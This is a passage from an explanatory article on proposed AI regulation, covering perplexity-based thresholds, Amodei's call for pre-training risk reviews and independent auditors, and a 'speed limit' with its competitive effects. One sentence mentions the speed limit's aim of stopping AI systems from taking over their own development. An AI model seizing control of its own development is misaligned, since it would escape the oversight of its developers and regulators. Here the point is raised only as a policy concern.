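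The proposals of November 2026 need the same scrutiny. Altman and Brockman want to base thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure means better prediction. The measure is objective, and OpenAI has begun to publish its own results although competitors could use them. But the figure depends on which text the tester chooses. It also reflects little of the skill a model acquires later, when its makers train it to carry out tasks, so a company could build a more dangerous system without crossing a threshold. OpenAI concedes that regulators or laboratories would need other tests as well.

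According to UA.News, Amodei wants laws that would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run, admit independent evaluators, and submit their models to government agencies or licensed auditors. A regulator could ban the release of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz's account of the five principles includes a speed limit meant to stop AI systems from taking over their own development entirely. Andreessen complains that auditors and paperwork burden small companies most.

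The effect of a speed limit on competition depends on how legislators write it. If it applied only to the most advanced models, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to wait while their rivals caught up, so greed would not explain either company asking for it. If it set a maximum rate of improvement for everyone, it would keep those two in front. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused Amodei of wanting to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper is not impartial, but its objection would apply to a uniform limit, even one proposed by a man who had feared AI since 2013.
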